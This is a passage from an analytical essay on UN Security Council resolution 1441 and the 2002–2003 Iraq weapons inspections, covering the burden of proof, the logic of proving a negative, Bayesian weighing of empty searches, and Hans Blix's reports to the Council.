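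Iraq could also no longer destroy banned items and records in secret. The Council made binding a letter from Hans Blix and the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, that allowed Iraq to destroy them only at the inspectors' request and in their presence. For example, an Iraqi officer who found a forgotten mustard shell in December 2002 was supposed to hand it over, even though this might show that the declaration his government had just submitted was incomplete.

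Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" failure to comply and cooperate fully would be a further material breach, which would be reported to the Council "for assessment". The "and" can mean that either failure was enough, or that a further breach required both. The second reading seems more natural, and under it the forgotten shell would not have put Iraq in further breach as long as Iraq gave the shell up and cooperated in other respects.

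After the vote, ambassadors narrowed the meaning of paragraph 4 a little further, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002). Ireland's representative pointed out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a breach is material only if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, and he expected the Council to apply the same definition to Iraq. Under that definition, a minor error in a declaration of several thousand pages would hardly count as a material breach. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, citing the sponsors' explanations, said that Iraq would probably need more than 30 days to describe its civilian chemical and biological programmes, and that a delay there would not be a violation.

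### What changed during the negotiations

The United States and Britain had first circulated a much harsher draft, which they never formally tabled. CASI, the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, published the text on its website at Cambridge University. The differences that bear on who would judge Iraq, and on what evidence, were these:

| Subject | First US–British draft | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
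| Chance to comply | No "final opportunity" | A "final opportunity", despite the existing breach |
| Declaration | Had to be "acceptable" as well as accurate, full and complete, and to include "all holdings" | Had to be accurate, full and complete, and to include "any holdings" |
| Inspection teams | Any permanent member could ask for a place on any team | UNMOVIC and the IAEA decided who was on the teams |
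| Suggesting sites and witnesses | Any permanent member could do so and receive a report on the results | Any UN member could do so, and the inspectors reported the results to the Council |
| Further breach | Authorised states to use "all necessary means" | Went to the Council "for assessment" |

The last and most important change was to have the Council meet between a breach and the response. Under the first draft, a false declaration combined with a failure to cooperate would itself have authorised force, and the text did not specify who had to establish that either had occurred. Any government willing to act could have decided for itself that the Iraqi declaration was false and gone to war.

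Two smaller changes support the same reading. The first draft called for an "acceptable" declaration, which would have made Iraq's compliance depend partly on other states' satisfaction, since a government could reject an accurate declaration that it didn't believe. Once that word was dropped, the declaration only had to be true and complete. The negotiators also changed "all holdings", which tends to imply that Iraq held something, to "any holdings", which leaves open the possibility that it held nothing. They may have made this second change only for style, so it is weak evidence.

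### Who would judge whether Iraq had complied

Both sponsors assured the Council that the adopted text contained no "automaticity", meaning that a further breach would not by itself authorise force. They said the matter would return to the Council for discussion, but did not promise that the Council would have to reach a decision.

The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that UNMOVIC, the IAEA "or a Member State" could report a breach. He added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution "does not constrain any Member State" from defending itself or enforcing earlier UN resolutions. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, was less explicit. He said he expected the Council to meet its responsibilities. If Iraq chose defiance, he said, Britain would ensure that Iraq's disarmament was completed, and he trusted that other members would join it.

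Other governments described a different procedure. Lavrov said the heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would report any disagreement over disarmament to the Council, which would then consider it. China's representative said the Council would take a position "only upon receipt" of such a report. France said the Council would evaluate how serious the violation was and draw the conclusions. Mexico's ambassador, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, said the inspectors would report and the Council would determine the nature of any failure. He wanted decisions based on "objectively verifiable facts" and insisted that any use of force needed the Council's explicit prior authorisation.

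The wording of resolution 1441 partly supports both sides. Paragraph 11 directs the heads of the two inspection bodies to report Iraqi failures, which supports the Russian and Chinese account. But paragraph 4 does not specify who must report, and under paragraph 12 the Council would meet after a report under paragraph 4 "or" paragraph 11. That suggests two kinds of report, and is consistent with Negroponte's claim that a member state could make one. The Council undertook to "consider the situation" after such a report, without specifying whether force required a second decision. In the preamble it also recalled resolution 678 of 1990, which had authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq from Kuwait and restore peace in the region. The invading governments later argued that they could still rely on this authority.

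The argument over the war's legality was therefore partly about what should happen if the Council could not agree. Mexico's view was that there could then be no war, so doubt about Iraq's weapons protected Iraq. The United States held that each state was then free to act on its own judgement, which meant that doubt did not protect Iraq from a state that had already made up its mind.

The Mexican rule would have left a wide range of uncertainty in which the Council could neither lift sanctions nor authorise force. In the earlier example, the strictest permanent member would lift the embargo only if it was 98 percent sure that Iraq had complied. Suppose the member most reluctant to go to war would authorise force only if it was 90 percent sure that Iraq had not complied. If the members shared an estimate anywhere between 10 and 98 percent that Iraq had complied, sanctions would continue and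 the Council would not authorise a war. Iraq would bear the burden of persuasion when the Council considered lifting sanctions, and its accusers would bear it when the Council considered force, even though the evidence was the same.

### Whether the burden was Iraq's

There is a good case that the burden of proof was plainly Iraq's. Iraq had accepted the terms of resolution 687 as a condition of the ceasefire. It knew what weapons it had made and where it had buried the wreckage, and it had destroyed much of the evidence in breach of those terms. By 2002 the Council had formally found Iraq in breach and offered it a last chance to comply, and a party in that position ordinarily has to show that it has complied. Some Council members described Iraq's obligation this way when they voted for resolution 1441. Bulgaria's representative called it a chance for Iraq to "convince the international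 community that it possesses no weapons of mass destruction". Ireland's said that Iraq had to "reassure the world".

These were explanations of vote, however, and the Council put neither phrase into the resolution. The Council gave the inspectors extensive powers to search, take samples and interview people in private, and it asked every UN member to supply information about banned Iraqi programmes. It would have had little reason to do this if Iraq had to prove everything and the Council only had to wait. French and Mexican diplomats could fairly reply that someone still had to assess what Iraq, the inspectors and other governments produced, and that the Council had reserved this task for itself.

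The first argument is convincing for the embargo, where paragraph 22 settled what happened if doubt remained, but much weaker for the use of force. Iraq certainly had a burden of production, because the Council had ordered it to declare its weapons, disclose its programmes, and open its sites and records. Readers combined those orders with the embargo rule and Iraq's record of deception, and inferred a duty to prove that no weapons remained. That inference is understandable, but it goes beyond the texts. If no weapons remained, a declaration saying so would have been accurate under paragraph 3 of resolution 1441 even if nobody could confirm it.

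Iraq could also violate the resolutions without having any weapons to hide, because a failure to disclose was itself a breach. If the declaration of December 2002 repeated Iraq's false account of how it disposed of biological agent, it contained a false statement of the kind that paragraph 4 covered, even though the agent was probably gone. The United States, however, treated Iraq's failure to cooperate as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

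## Proving a negative and the evidential weight of finding nothing

The resolutions never explained how anyone could confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons left. The popular saying "you can't prove a negative" implies that nobody could, but the philosopher Steven Hales (2005) argues in *You Can Prove a Negative* that the saying is false. In his summary of the paper, he lists weapons of mass destruction in Iraq alongside Santa Claus, unicorns and Bigfoot as things whose non-existence people wrongly think they cannot prove. He maintains that people can prove a negative to the same extent that they can prove anything else.

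A year after the invasion, Hans Blix asked an audience in Berkeley how anyone could prove that there was no tennis ball in the room, or no anthrax in all of Iraq (IAEA Bulletin, 2004). He offered both as examples of a hard problem, but a few people could settle the question of the tennis ball in an hour, for reasons that do not apply to anthrax.

### Three ways to show that something is absent

One way to prove that something is absent is to search every place it could be. This works for a tennis ball in a room because the room has walls, the ball is too big to overlook, and someone can stand at the door to stop anyone from carrying it out. Iraq is larger than Germany, a vial of anthrax spores fits in a pocket, and officials could move it between buildings while inspectors worked. Resolution 1441 let inspectors stop vehicles and aircraft from moving around a site during a visit, but material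 could still be moved between other sites. UNMOVIC had 84 inspectors in the whole country at the end of February, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003).

The wording of the claim also matters. Anthrax bacteria occur naturally in soil and livestock, so the claim that there is no anthrax anywhere in Iraq could be false even if Iraq had never had a weapons programme. Inspectors have a better chance of verifying a narrower claim, such as that Iraq has no factory producing anthrax for weapons.

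Another way to prove a negative is to account for a known total. If a sealed box held twelve tennis balls and all twelve are on the table, none are missing. The method fails if the box might have held thirteen. UNMOVIC had this problem with Iraq's R-400 aerial bombs, some of which Iraq had filled with biological agents. In early 2003 Iraq was digging up the remains of bombs it had destroyed in 1991. Blix told the Council, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003), that the excavation might at best establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed at that site. Accounting for all the bombs would also require knowing how many Iraq had made.

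A total is also hard to check when some of the material has been used up. HMX is a high explosive that has civilian uses but can also help set off a nuclear weapon. The IAEA had sealed 228 tonnes of it by December 1998, according to the agency's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). Iraq declared that it had since moved 32 tonnes elsewhere for civilian use. Inspectors verified the remaining 196 tonnes, examined the records for the other 32, and detected HMX in samples from the sites where Iraq said it had stored the explosive. They had no technical method of measuring how much had exploded.

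The remaining way to prove a negative is to look for traces that the thing would have left. Hales uses unicorns as his example. If unicorns had existed, there would be evidence in the fossil record; there is none; so unicorns never existed. The argument is valid, but its first premise may be false, because most animals leave no fossils. Biologists long believed that the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out with the dinosaurs, since they knew of no later fossils. In 1938 someone caught a live one off South Africa.

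Arguments of this kind never remove all doubt, but Hales argues that the same is true of positive claims that rest on experience. An inspector who sees a missile in a warehouse could be looking at a good replica. A court or the Security Council can't demand more certainty for a negative claim than experience can provide for any claim, but it can ask how likely a search was to find the thing if it had been there.

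### Why an empty search still counts

While UNMOVIC was searching Iraq and finding very little, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". According to The A.V. Club's review, *Hans Blix*, Blix remarked in his memoir *Disarming Iraq* that for once he agreed with Rumsfeld.

The saying comes from a Victorian dispute about glaciers. In 1895 the geologist Thomas Sheppard used it to argue that an ice sheet could have covered part of England without leaving a ridge of debris at its edge, and he credited the phrase to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence when he denied that the sea had once covered a large area of land. He reasoned that the sea would have left traces in countless places, and geologists had found hardly any. Bell could hold both views consistently if he expected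 the sea to leave far more evidence than the ice.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. Let $W$ be the claim that Iraq has banned weapons and $F$ the event that inspectors find some. The rule gives the probability of weapons after a find:

$$P(W \mid F) = P(W) \times \frac{P(F \mid W)}{P(F)}.$$

If a find would make weapons more probable, the fraction must be greater than 1. A find is then more likely if Iraq has weapons than it is overall, so that $P(F \mid W) > P(F)$. Subtracting both sides from 1 shows that an empty search is less likely if Iraq has weapons than it is overall:

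$$P(\text{not } F \mid W) < P(\text{not } F).$$

Applying Bayes' rule to the empty search then gives

$$P(W \mid \text{not } F) = P(W) \times \frac{P(\text{not } F \mid W)}{P(\text{not } F)} < P(W).$$

If finding weapons would have raised the probability that they existed, searching and finding none must lower it. A government that would have treated a hidden stockpile as proof of its case could not consistently treat an empty search as uninformative. It could still favour war after lowering its estimate if it thought missing a weapon would be far worse than invading needlessly.

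The size of the change depends on how often the search would miss real weapons. Suppose an observer starts out 90 percent sure that Iraq has weapons, and assume that inspectors never mistake something harmless for a weapon. Out of 100 imaginary Iraqs, 90 have weapons and 10 do not. A search that misses real weapons half the time comes up empty in 45 of the 90 and in all of the 10. That makes 55 empty searches, and weapons are present in 45 of them, or 82 percent. If the search misses only a tenth of the time, it comes up empty in 9 of the 90 and again in all of the 10, and the probability of weapons falls to 9 in 19, or 47 percent. With $p$ as the starting probability and $m$ as the probability of a miss, the general formula is

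$$P(W \mid \text{not } F) = \frac{p \times m}{p \times m + (1 - p)}.$$

If $m$ is 1, the search could never have succeeded and the estimate stays at 90 percent. The IAEA's inspections in Iraq before 1991 were close to this. Under Blix, the agency failed to detect an advanced nuclear weapons programme. He accepted responsibility, and he explained in Berkeley that the agency had designed its inspections in the 1970s to check countries like Germany rather than dictatorships building weapons in secret. When such an inspection finds nothing, the result is almost no evidence that the weapons don't exist, but people can mistake it for good evidence. Blix said an inspection of this kind is worse than none because it can give people a false sense of security.

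The philosopher Elliott Sober analyses the saying in terms of probability and concludes that it is false if taken literally. The saying does little harm when a search had only a small chance of finding anything, because finding nothing then barely changes the probability that the thing is there. When the search would very probably have succeeded, an empty result is strong evidence of absence. *The epistemology of absence based inference* develops a similar condition, which the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls epistemic coverage. A person can infer from a source's silence that something has not happened if the source would reliably have reported it to her. Someone who reads a national newspaper can conclude that no earthquake destroyed the capital yesterday, but not that nobody burgled a house in the next street.

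People who agree on how reliable a search is can still draw different conclusions when it finds nothing, because they started with different estimates. Suppose a search misses weapons a tenth of the time when they are there. If it finds nothing, an observer who was 99 percent sure of weapons is still 91 percent sure, while one who started at 50 percent drops to 9 percent. High starting estimates were common in 2002, in Washington and elsewhere. Blix later said that in December of that year he too had thought Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, although he kept this belief out of his reports.

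### How hundreds of searches can count for little

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections, but searches often fail for the same reason, so the inspections can't be counted as independent tests. If the weapons are in a cellar that no inspector knows about, the inspectors will miss them on every visit to every other building. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the evidence from finding nothing. If each search missed half the time, independently of the others, ten empty searches would reduce a 90 percent estimate that the weapons exist to less than 1 percent.

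Suppose that, if Iraq has weapons, there is a 20 percent chance that it has hidden them where none of these searches can reach. Otherwise each search has a 62.5 percent chance of finding them, so the first search still misses them half the time overall. The table shows the probability that Iraq has weapons, starting from 90 percent.

| Empty searches | All searches independent | One-in-five chance that weapons are out of reach |
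|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 69% | 74% |
| 5 | 22% | 65% |
| 10 | under 1% | 64% |

In the right-hand column the estimate never falls below about 64 percent, however many times the inspectors repeat the same kind of search.

These figures also show that the argument that finding nothing only shows how well Iraq hid its weapons is partly right. The probability that Iraq has weapons out of reach rises from 18 percent at the start to 63 percent after five empty searches. But the probability that Iraq has no weapons rises by the same factor, from 10 to 35 percent. Both rise because the searches have almost ruled out weapons in ordinary hiding places, and inspectors cannot tell the two possibilities apart by searching those places again. They would need a different method, such as stopping trucks, or a witness who knows about the cellar.

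### What UNMOVIC's searches were worth

UNMOVIC inspected factories, ammunition depots, universities, presidential sites, farms and private houses, always without notice. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, 22 percent of the 731 inspections concerned chemical weapons, 28 percent biological weapons and 30 percent missiles, while mixed teams carried out the rest. By the end of February, inspectors had taken more than 200 chemical and more than 100 biological samples. They had screened three quarters of these in their Baghdad laboratory, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations. Blix (2003) reported in June, in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, that UNMOVIC had never found evidence of continuing weapons programmes or significant quantities of banned items.

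The inspectors did find a number of empty 122-millimetre chemical munitions at the Al Ukhaidhir military stores on 16 January 2003. An Iraqi commission then looked for more and reported four at another depot, Al Taji, where UNMOVIC found two more. Blix told the Council that more inspections were needed to determine whether these were the tip of an iceberg or fragments of one that Iraq had destroyed long before. An army with a hidden chemical arsenal might well leave a few empty warheads lying around, but so might one that had hurriedly destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions. The find was therefore weak evidence for a hidden arsenal.

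The visits to sites named by foreign intelligence services are more informative. By the end of February, about a dozen countries had given UNMOVIC information, much of which it had used in its inspections. Blix said in Berkeley that the inspectors found something at such sites in only three cases. He listed a collection of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads, none of which was a usable weapon of mass destruction.

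Iraq's accusers expected to find something at these sites, so a search there should have had a better chance than a search of an ordinary depot. The poor results also cast doubt on the intelligence. The calculation above keeps the starting estimate fixed at 90 percent, but a government that had reached that figure by trusting certain informants had reason to reconsider it when their tips turned up nothing, and should then have lowered its estimate by more than the formula indicates. If governments were withholding their best leads, the empty sites proved less. Blix told the Council in March that he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

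Most of the other sites were much weaker tests. UNSCOM had already inspected 323 of the 411, and a government hiding weapons would probably have avoided buildings that inspectors had known for years. But Iraq might have restarted work at its old factories during the four years without inspections, since production equipment is costly and hard to replace. Inspectors could check for that by visiting each building and comparing it with their records from before 1998.

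Brewer, writing about geology, argues that treating missing evidence as evidence of absence is useful partly because it pushes researchers to examine the assumptions that could explain the gap. People who thought UNMOVIC was overlooking real weapons likewise had to suggest how, and inspectors could test some of their suggestions. Intelligence agencies claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in trucks. UNMOVIC made several inspections to check and found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but nothing banned. Agencies also reported underground facilities, so inspectors looked for them in the buildings they visited and used ground-penetrating radar at several locations, but found none for chemical or biological weapons.

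Both checks were limited. In March UNMOVIC still had no system of random road checks, and Blix said he would need more staff for that and for underground searches. Inspectors would almost certainly have missed a truck that stayed away from the sites they visited.

Small items were an even greater problem. UNMOVIC missed both the seed cultures and the old chemical munitions found after the invasion, though these were small or left over from before 1991.

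Advance warning would have undermined even the surprise visits. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intelligence to the Council to support his government's claim that Iraq was hiding weapons and interfering with the inspections. UNMOVIC replied in its quarterly report that it had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew about any inspection in advance. This is also an argument from missing evidence, and it needs the same scrutiny. Inspectors might notice fresh tyre tracks or an empty storeroom with clean floors, but with a day's notice Iraq could probably have removed a few crates without leaving a sign, though clearing out a production line in that time would have been much harder.

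Interviews might have helped with some of these difficulties, because a witness can reveal a hiding place that nobody would think to search. UNMOVIC asked for private interviews with 54 Iraqi scientists and obtained 14, all in about the last two months of its work. Blix doubted that people could speak freely inside Iraq, and he had not yet arranged any interviews abroad.

The evidential value of the inspections therefore depended on the claim being tested. Suppose they would have missed an active production programme 25 percent of the time and a few hidden vials 95 percent of the time. Someone who was 90 percent sure of each beforehand should have been 69 percent sure of the programme after they found nothing, and still nearly 90 percent sure of the vials. Both miss rates are guesses, but the rate for vials must be much higher. By March 2003 UNMOVIC's results gave governments good reason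 to doubt that Iraq was making chemical and biological weapons on a large scale, but very little reason to conclude that no banned item remained anywhere.

### How close the nuclear inspectors came

The IAEA was in a better position, although its teams averaged only 14 inspectors and other experts. They carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations and entered more than 1,600 buildings. To make its own nuclear weapon, a country needs uranium, a plant to enrich it or a reactor to make plutonium, specialised equipment and many trained people, and inspectors can look for each separately.

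Uranium was the easiest to check because all the compounds that Iraq was known to have bought or made, and that anyone could practically recover, had either left the country by 1994 or remained in IAEA custody. In December 2002 inspectors counted the items in the main store, checked the tags, weighed the material and measured its enrichment, and they found no discrepancies. This method, like that of the twelve tennis balls, could not rule out uranium that Iraq had imported secretly, because it accounted only for the known material.

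The inspectors looked for traces of undeclared activity. They collected 91 samples of water, sediment and other material along Iraq's main watercourses, reinstalled air samplers, and drove about 8,000 kilometres with radiation detectors. The water survey picked up radioisotopes from Iraq's permitted medical treatments, which gave the inspectors some evidence of how sensitive that method was. The experts' night-time test in the *Corfu Channel* case served a similar purpose. Finding nothing is stronger evidence when the searchers have shown that their method can detect something faint. Inspectors searching for a hidden data centre would similarly want to know how small a site their methods could detect.

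Staff and equipment gave further clues. Less than a third of the staff who had worked on Iraq's centrifuges, which enrich uranium, remained in the company that succeeded their group. The IAEA also found all the critical machine tools it had previously inspected and tagged. Different kinds of checks are less likely to fail together than repeated visits to similar buildings. If four checks were fully independent and each had a 30 percent chance of missing a revived programme, all four would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Finding nothing in all four would then lower a 90 percent estimate that the programme existed to about 7 percent. The real checks were not fully independent, since Iraq could have bypassed several of them at once by buying finished bomb material from abroad.

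The IAEA could sometimes disprove an accusation by establishing what had happened instead. Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes, which might have been meant for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for copying an imported rocket, and this time it had design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples to support its account. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

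A second accusation failed because the documents behind it were forged. Several states had supplied these documents, which described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The IAEA identified the forgery by comparing them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and outside experts agreed. The agency added that the forgery did not show that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. Discrediting the documents removed one reason to believe that it had, leaving the probability of an attempt roughly what it would have been without them.

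In a January 2003 update republished by ReliefWeb, the IAEA listed questions unresolved since 1998 about Iraq's progress in weapons design and centrifuges, the foreign help it had received, and the lack of evidence that it had abandoned its nuclear programme for good. The agency did not regard these as key disarmament issues. Design work was the hardest part to rule out, because it can be done in ordinary offices and laboratories. The inspectors had found no sign of design work after 1991, but they wanted more time before drawing a conclusion, since a finished design would have mattered a great deal if Iraq had smuggled in weapons-grade material.

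Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, had told the Council in January that he expected to give "credible assurance" within a few months that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, as UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reported. When the inspectors left in March, the agency estimated that it still needed two to three months, provided that Iraq kept cooperating. It could report only that its search had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived programme. Before giving credible assurance that Iraq had no programme, it wanted to complete its checks on equipment, materials and possible weapons work.

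The IAEA told the Council that even the assurance it hoped to give would have carried some uncertainty. It planned to deal with this by continuing to monitor Iraq indefinitely, through surprise visits, environmental sampling and regular declarations. This would have given inspectors further chances to find anything they had overlooked, and made it riskier for Iraq to try to start again.

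## Hans Blix's distinction between "unaccounted for" and "existing"

UNMOVIC could not offer the Council even the limited assurance that the IAEA hoped to give. Hans Blix had to report on weapons that Iraq had once possessed, that his inspectors had not found, and that Iraq could not show it had destroyed. Between November 2002 and March 2003 he told the Council that such weapons were unaccounted for, but he would not say that they existed. He held that Iraq had to produce the evidence, and that if it failed to do so, the question stayed open because the failure did not show that Iraq still had the weapons.

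### What Blix told the Council

Blix met Iraqi officials in Baghdad about a week before inspections resumed. They were unsure how to prepare the declaration that resolution 1441 required, and wondered whether it had to cover even civilian chemistry such as making plastic slippers. Blix said he had no authority to interpret the resolution, but that in his personal view Iraq should fully declare any weapons programmes, and if it still claimed to have none, it would need to supply convincing documents or other evidence. He reported the exchange to the Security Council on 25 November, in a statement that the UN later published alongside his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003).

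On 19 December, after a first reading of Iraq's declaration, Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons. On most open issues, he said, Iraq's account lacked supporting evidence, such as documents, testimony or wreckage, but nothing contradicted it. On a few, UNMOVIC had information that seemed to conflict with Iraq's account. For anthrax, for example, there were signs that Iraq's production and destruction figures might be wrong.

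That month a journalist from PBS NewsHour suggested to Blix that the burden of proof was on Iraq. Blix agreed that it was, "if they want to create confidence" that no weapons were left. If Iraq failed to produce evidence, it would not win the Council's confidence, but that failure would not show that Iraq had weapons.

Iraqi officials argued that inspectors had been given free access and had found nothing, which confirmed that Iraq was disarmed. On 9 January, Blix replied that a court may acquit a person accused of possessing illegal weapons for lack of evidence, but that a lack of evidence could not create confidence in a state that had used such weapons. Such a state could offer budgets, letters of credit, records of production, transport or destruction, or interviews with people who had not been intimidated. Without evidence that gave "a high degree of assurance", inspectors could not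 close a file on the ground that Iraq could not prove a negative. They would have to conclude that the absence of the item was "not assured", which is weaker than concluding that the item existed.

Iraqi officials liked to say that Iraq deserved the benefit of the doubt if nobody had evidence against it. Blix (2003) replied in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned items nor that it had none, and he doubted that anyone presumed it had none after the inspections of the 1990s. "Presumptions do not solve the problem," he said. He wanted Iraq to cooperate on "substance", by handing over weapons or proving that they were gone, as well as on "process", which mainly meant opening doors to inspectors. He contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had decided on its own to give up its nuclear weapons and had welcomed inspectors to convince others that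 it had done so.

At a press conference in Baghdad on 9 February, Blix explained that an unresolved issue did not necessarily mean that there were weapons: "it means we don't know". Five days later, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) stated that many banned weapons were not accounted for, including some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix said that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not exclude the possibility. He said Iraq should either present the weapons for destruction or provide credible evidence that they did not exist. He accepted that some of this evidence might be hard for Iraq to provide, but said that finding it was not the inspectors' task.

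In his quarterly report on 7 March, Blix again asked for credible accounts of the missing items, or for the items themselves "if they exist".

### The Air Force document

The figure of 1,000 tonnes that Blix mentioned on 14 February was calculated from an Iraqi record known as the Air Force document, which listed the bombs, including chemical bombs, that Iraq's air force had used in the war with Iran. An UNSCOM inspector found the document in 1998 in a safe at air force headquarters, but the Iraqi officials accompanying her took it away. Iraq gave it to UNMOVIC in late 2002.

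Blix told the Council on 19 December that the document might help settle how many chemical weapons remained. By 9 January his analysts had concluded that it would not, because its figures did not match Iraq's declarations. On 27 January he reported that, according to the document, the air force had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared using 19,500. The difference was 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent.

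Here the inspectors were trying to account for a total, a method they called a material balance. Let $M$ be the number of chemical bombs that Iraq filled, $U$ the number it used in the war, and $D$ the number that it or others destroyed or that it lost. The number remaining is

$$R = M - U - D.$$

Iraq claimed that no bombs were left, so its account had $R = 0$ and $U = 19{,}500$. If $U$ is changed to 13,000 and the other two figures stay the same, $R = 6{,}500$. But $R$ would still be zero if Iraq had also declared 6,500 more bombs than it filled, or had left 6,500 out of its figures for destruction and loss.

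Because the figures differed, the document and the declaration could not both be full and correct counts of the bombs Iraq had used. That gave the inspectors good reason to distrust Iraq's accounting for its chemical bombs in general. Iraq had also kept the document from UNSCOM, which made it harder to assume an innocent mistake.

The discrepancy did not show that anyone had seen the 6,500 bombs since the war with Iran, or that they had ever existed. The document might have left out some air force units or some months of the war. The officials who wrote the declaration might have lacked complete records and overestimated both production and use. Iraq might still have had the bombs in 1988 and lost them in the Gulf War. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) notes that many thousands of chemical bombs and rockets were destroyed in that war. Iraq might also have kept the bombs hidden.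 If so, it had a reason not to hand over the document, although it could hardly deny that the document existed after an inspector had held it.

On 27 January, Blix said that without evidence to the contrary, "we must assume that these quantities are now unaccounted for". He was assuming only that nobody had explained what became of the bombs, but a listener could easily have thought he was assuming they existed. He did not apply his warning about jumping to conclusions to this example until 14 February.

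UNMOVIC (2004) reported that Iraq had returned some unused chemical munitions to the Muthanna State Establishment, its main chemical weapons complex, after the war with Iran ended in August 1988. UNMOVIC did not know whether Iraq had returned the rest, because Iraq had not supplied enough information on production, deployment, use and stocks. UNMOVIC also thought that military units might have mixed some chemical munitions with conventional ones by mistake.

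The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, which makes a hidden arsenal of 6,500 bombs very unlikely. The group could not examine all of Iraq's conventional munitions, partly because there were so many, so it concentrated on the most likely sites. Neither its conclusion nor UNMOVIC's report explains what happened to the 6,500 bombs, and Iraq's accounts remained inconsistent.

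### How both sides used his reports

On 9 January, while Blix was telling the Council that the question remained open, Iraq and the United States both declared it settled. General Hussam Mohammed Amin, the head of Iraq's liaison with the inspectors, said the declaration "proved that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction", according to PBS NewsHour's *U.N. Inspectors Say They've Found No "Smoking Gun" in Iraq* (2003). In an exchange recorded in the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Interim Security Council Briefing on Iraq, January 9*, the White House spokesman Ari Fleischer told reporters, "We know for a fact that there are weapons there." When a reporter asked what the search was for, in that case, Fleischer read out Blix's statement that Iraq must present credible evidence if it wanted to create confidence. That statement supported a demand that Iraq produce evidence, but not Fleischer's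 claim that the weapons existed.

Before the inspectors returned, American intelligence analysts had already treated missing evidence as a sign that weapons existed. In an October 2002 paper quoted in *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons*, the CIA wrote that discrepancies in Iraq's declarations "suggest that Iraq retains a small force" of Scud-type missiles. The word "suggest" made this more cautious than Fleischer's statement, but the agency still drew a conclusion that Blix would not.

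Colin Powell used Blix's reports more carefully in his presentation of 5 February. According to the UN Security Council's record, he quoted Blix's remark that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted its disarmament, and said that the Council had placed the burden on Iraq to comply, not on the inspectors to find what Iraq was hiding. This was close to Blix's view of who had to produce the evidence. But Powell was arguing that Iraq had the weapons. Iraq's failure to produce evidence could not establish that, so he had to rely on his government's intelligence.

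### Whether Blix armed the case for war

Given how American officials used his reports, Blix arguably helped make the case for war, whatever he intended. His lists of missing items gave governments alarming numbers backed by the UN's authority, which they could quote without his warnings. A figure such as 1,000 tonnes is also easier to remember than the explanation of what it means.

Blix also made at least one mistake that strengthened the case against Iraq. On 27 January he told the Council that the empty rocket warheads found at Al Ukhaidhir had been in a relatively new bunker. He said Iraq must therefore have moved them there in the past few years, when it should not have had any. Blix withdrew this on 9 February, after UNMOVIC established that the bunker was not new and the warheads could have been there since 1991, as Iraq claimed. But he had made the original statement at a closely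 watched open meeting of the Council, and he corrected it at a press conference in Baghdad, four days after Powell's presentation.

In Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, an interview of June 2003, Blix said he had warned "specifically and explicitly" against equating "not accounted for" with "existing". He was surprised that so many in the American military had expected to find large stocks of chemical weapons as soon as they entered Iraq. They would not have assumed this, he said, if they had studied UNSCOM's and UNMOVIC's reports. He also used the courtroom comparison in Iraq's favour this time, saying that a court may not treat a defendant as guilty of a second offence merely because he committed the first. His refusal to presume Iraq guilty is consistent with his position in January, when he had refused to presume it innocent.

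The record largely supports his defence. On 9 January he said that he had not asserted that Iraq had banned items, and on 27 January he said that the UN reports listing the open issues did not claim that weapons remained. He also could not properly have left out the open issues, because the Council had ordered UNMOVIC to address them in resolution 1284, and keeping quiet about a gap of 6,500 bombs would have withheld from members something the inspectors knew. UNMOVIC also believed that the Council had asked for precisely defined tasks partly to protect Iraq from new demands for evidence once it had met the old ones.

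Blix's defence is weakest on anthrax. On 27 January he said there were "strong indications" that Iraq had produced more than the 8,500 litres it declared, and had kept some after the date it claimed to have destroyed it all. Iraq had also left out of its new declaration a table showing the import of some 650 kilograms of bacterial growth media, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. It had renumbered the pages, so the omission looked deliberate. Blix said only that the anthrax "might still exist", but a listener could reasonably have thought that UNMOVIC believed it did. In the June interview he told Arms Control Today that this was the one case where he had come very close to asserting that something remained. He decided against it after reviewing the evidence with his scientists and finding it "not compelling".

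### Whether he asked too little of Iraq

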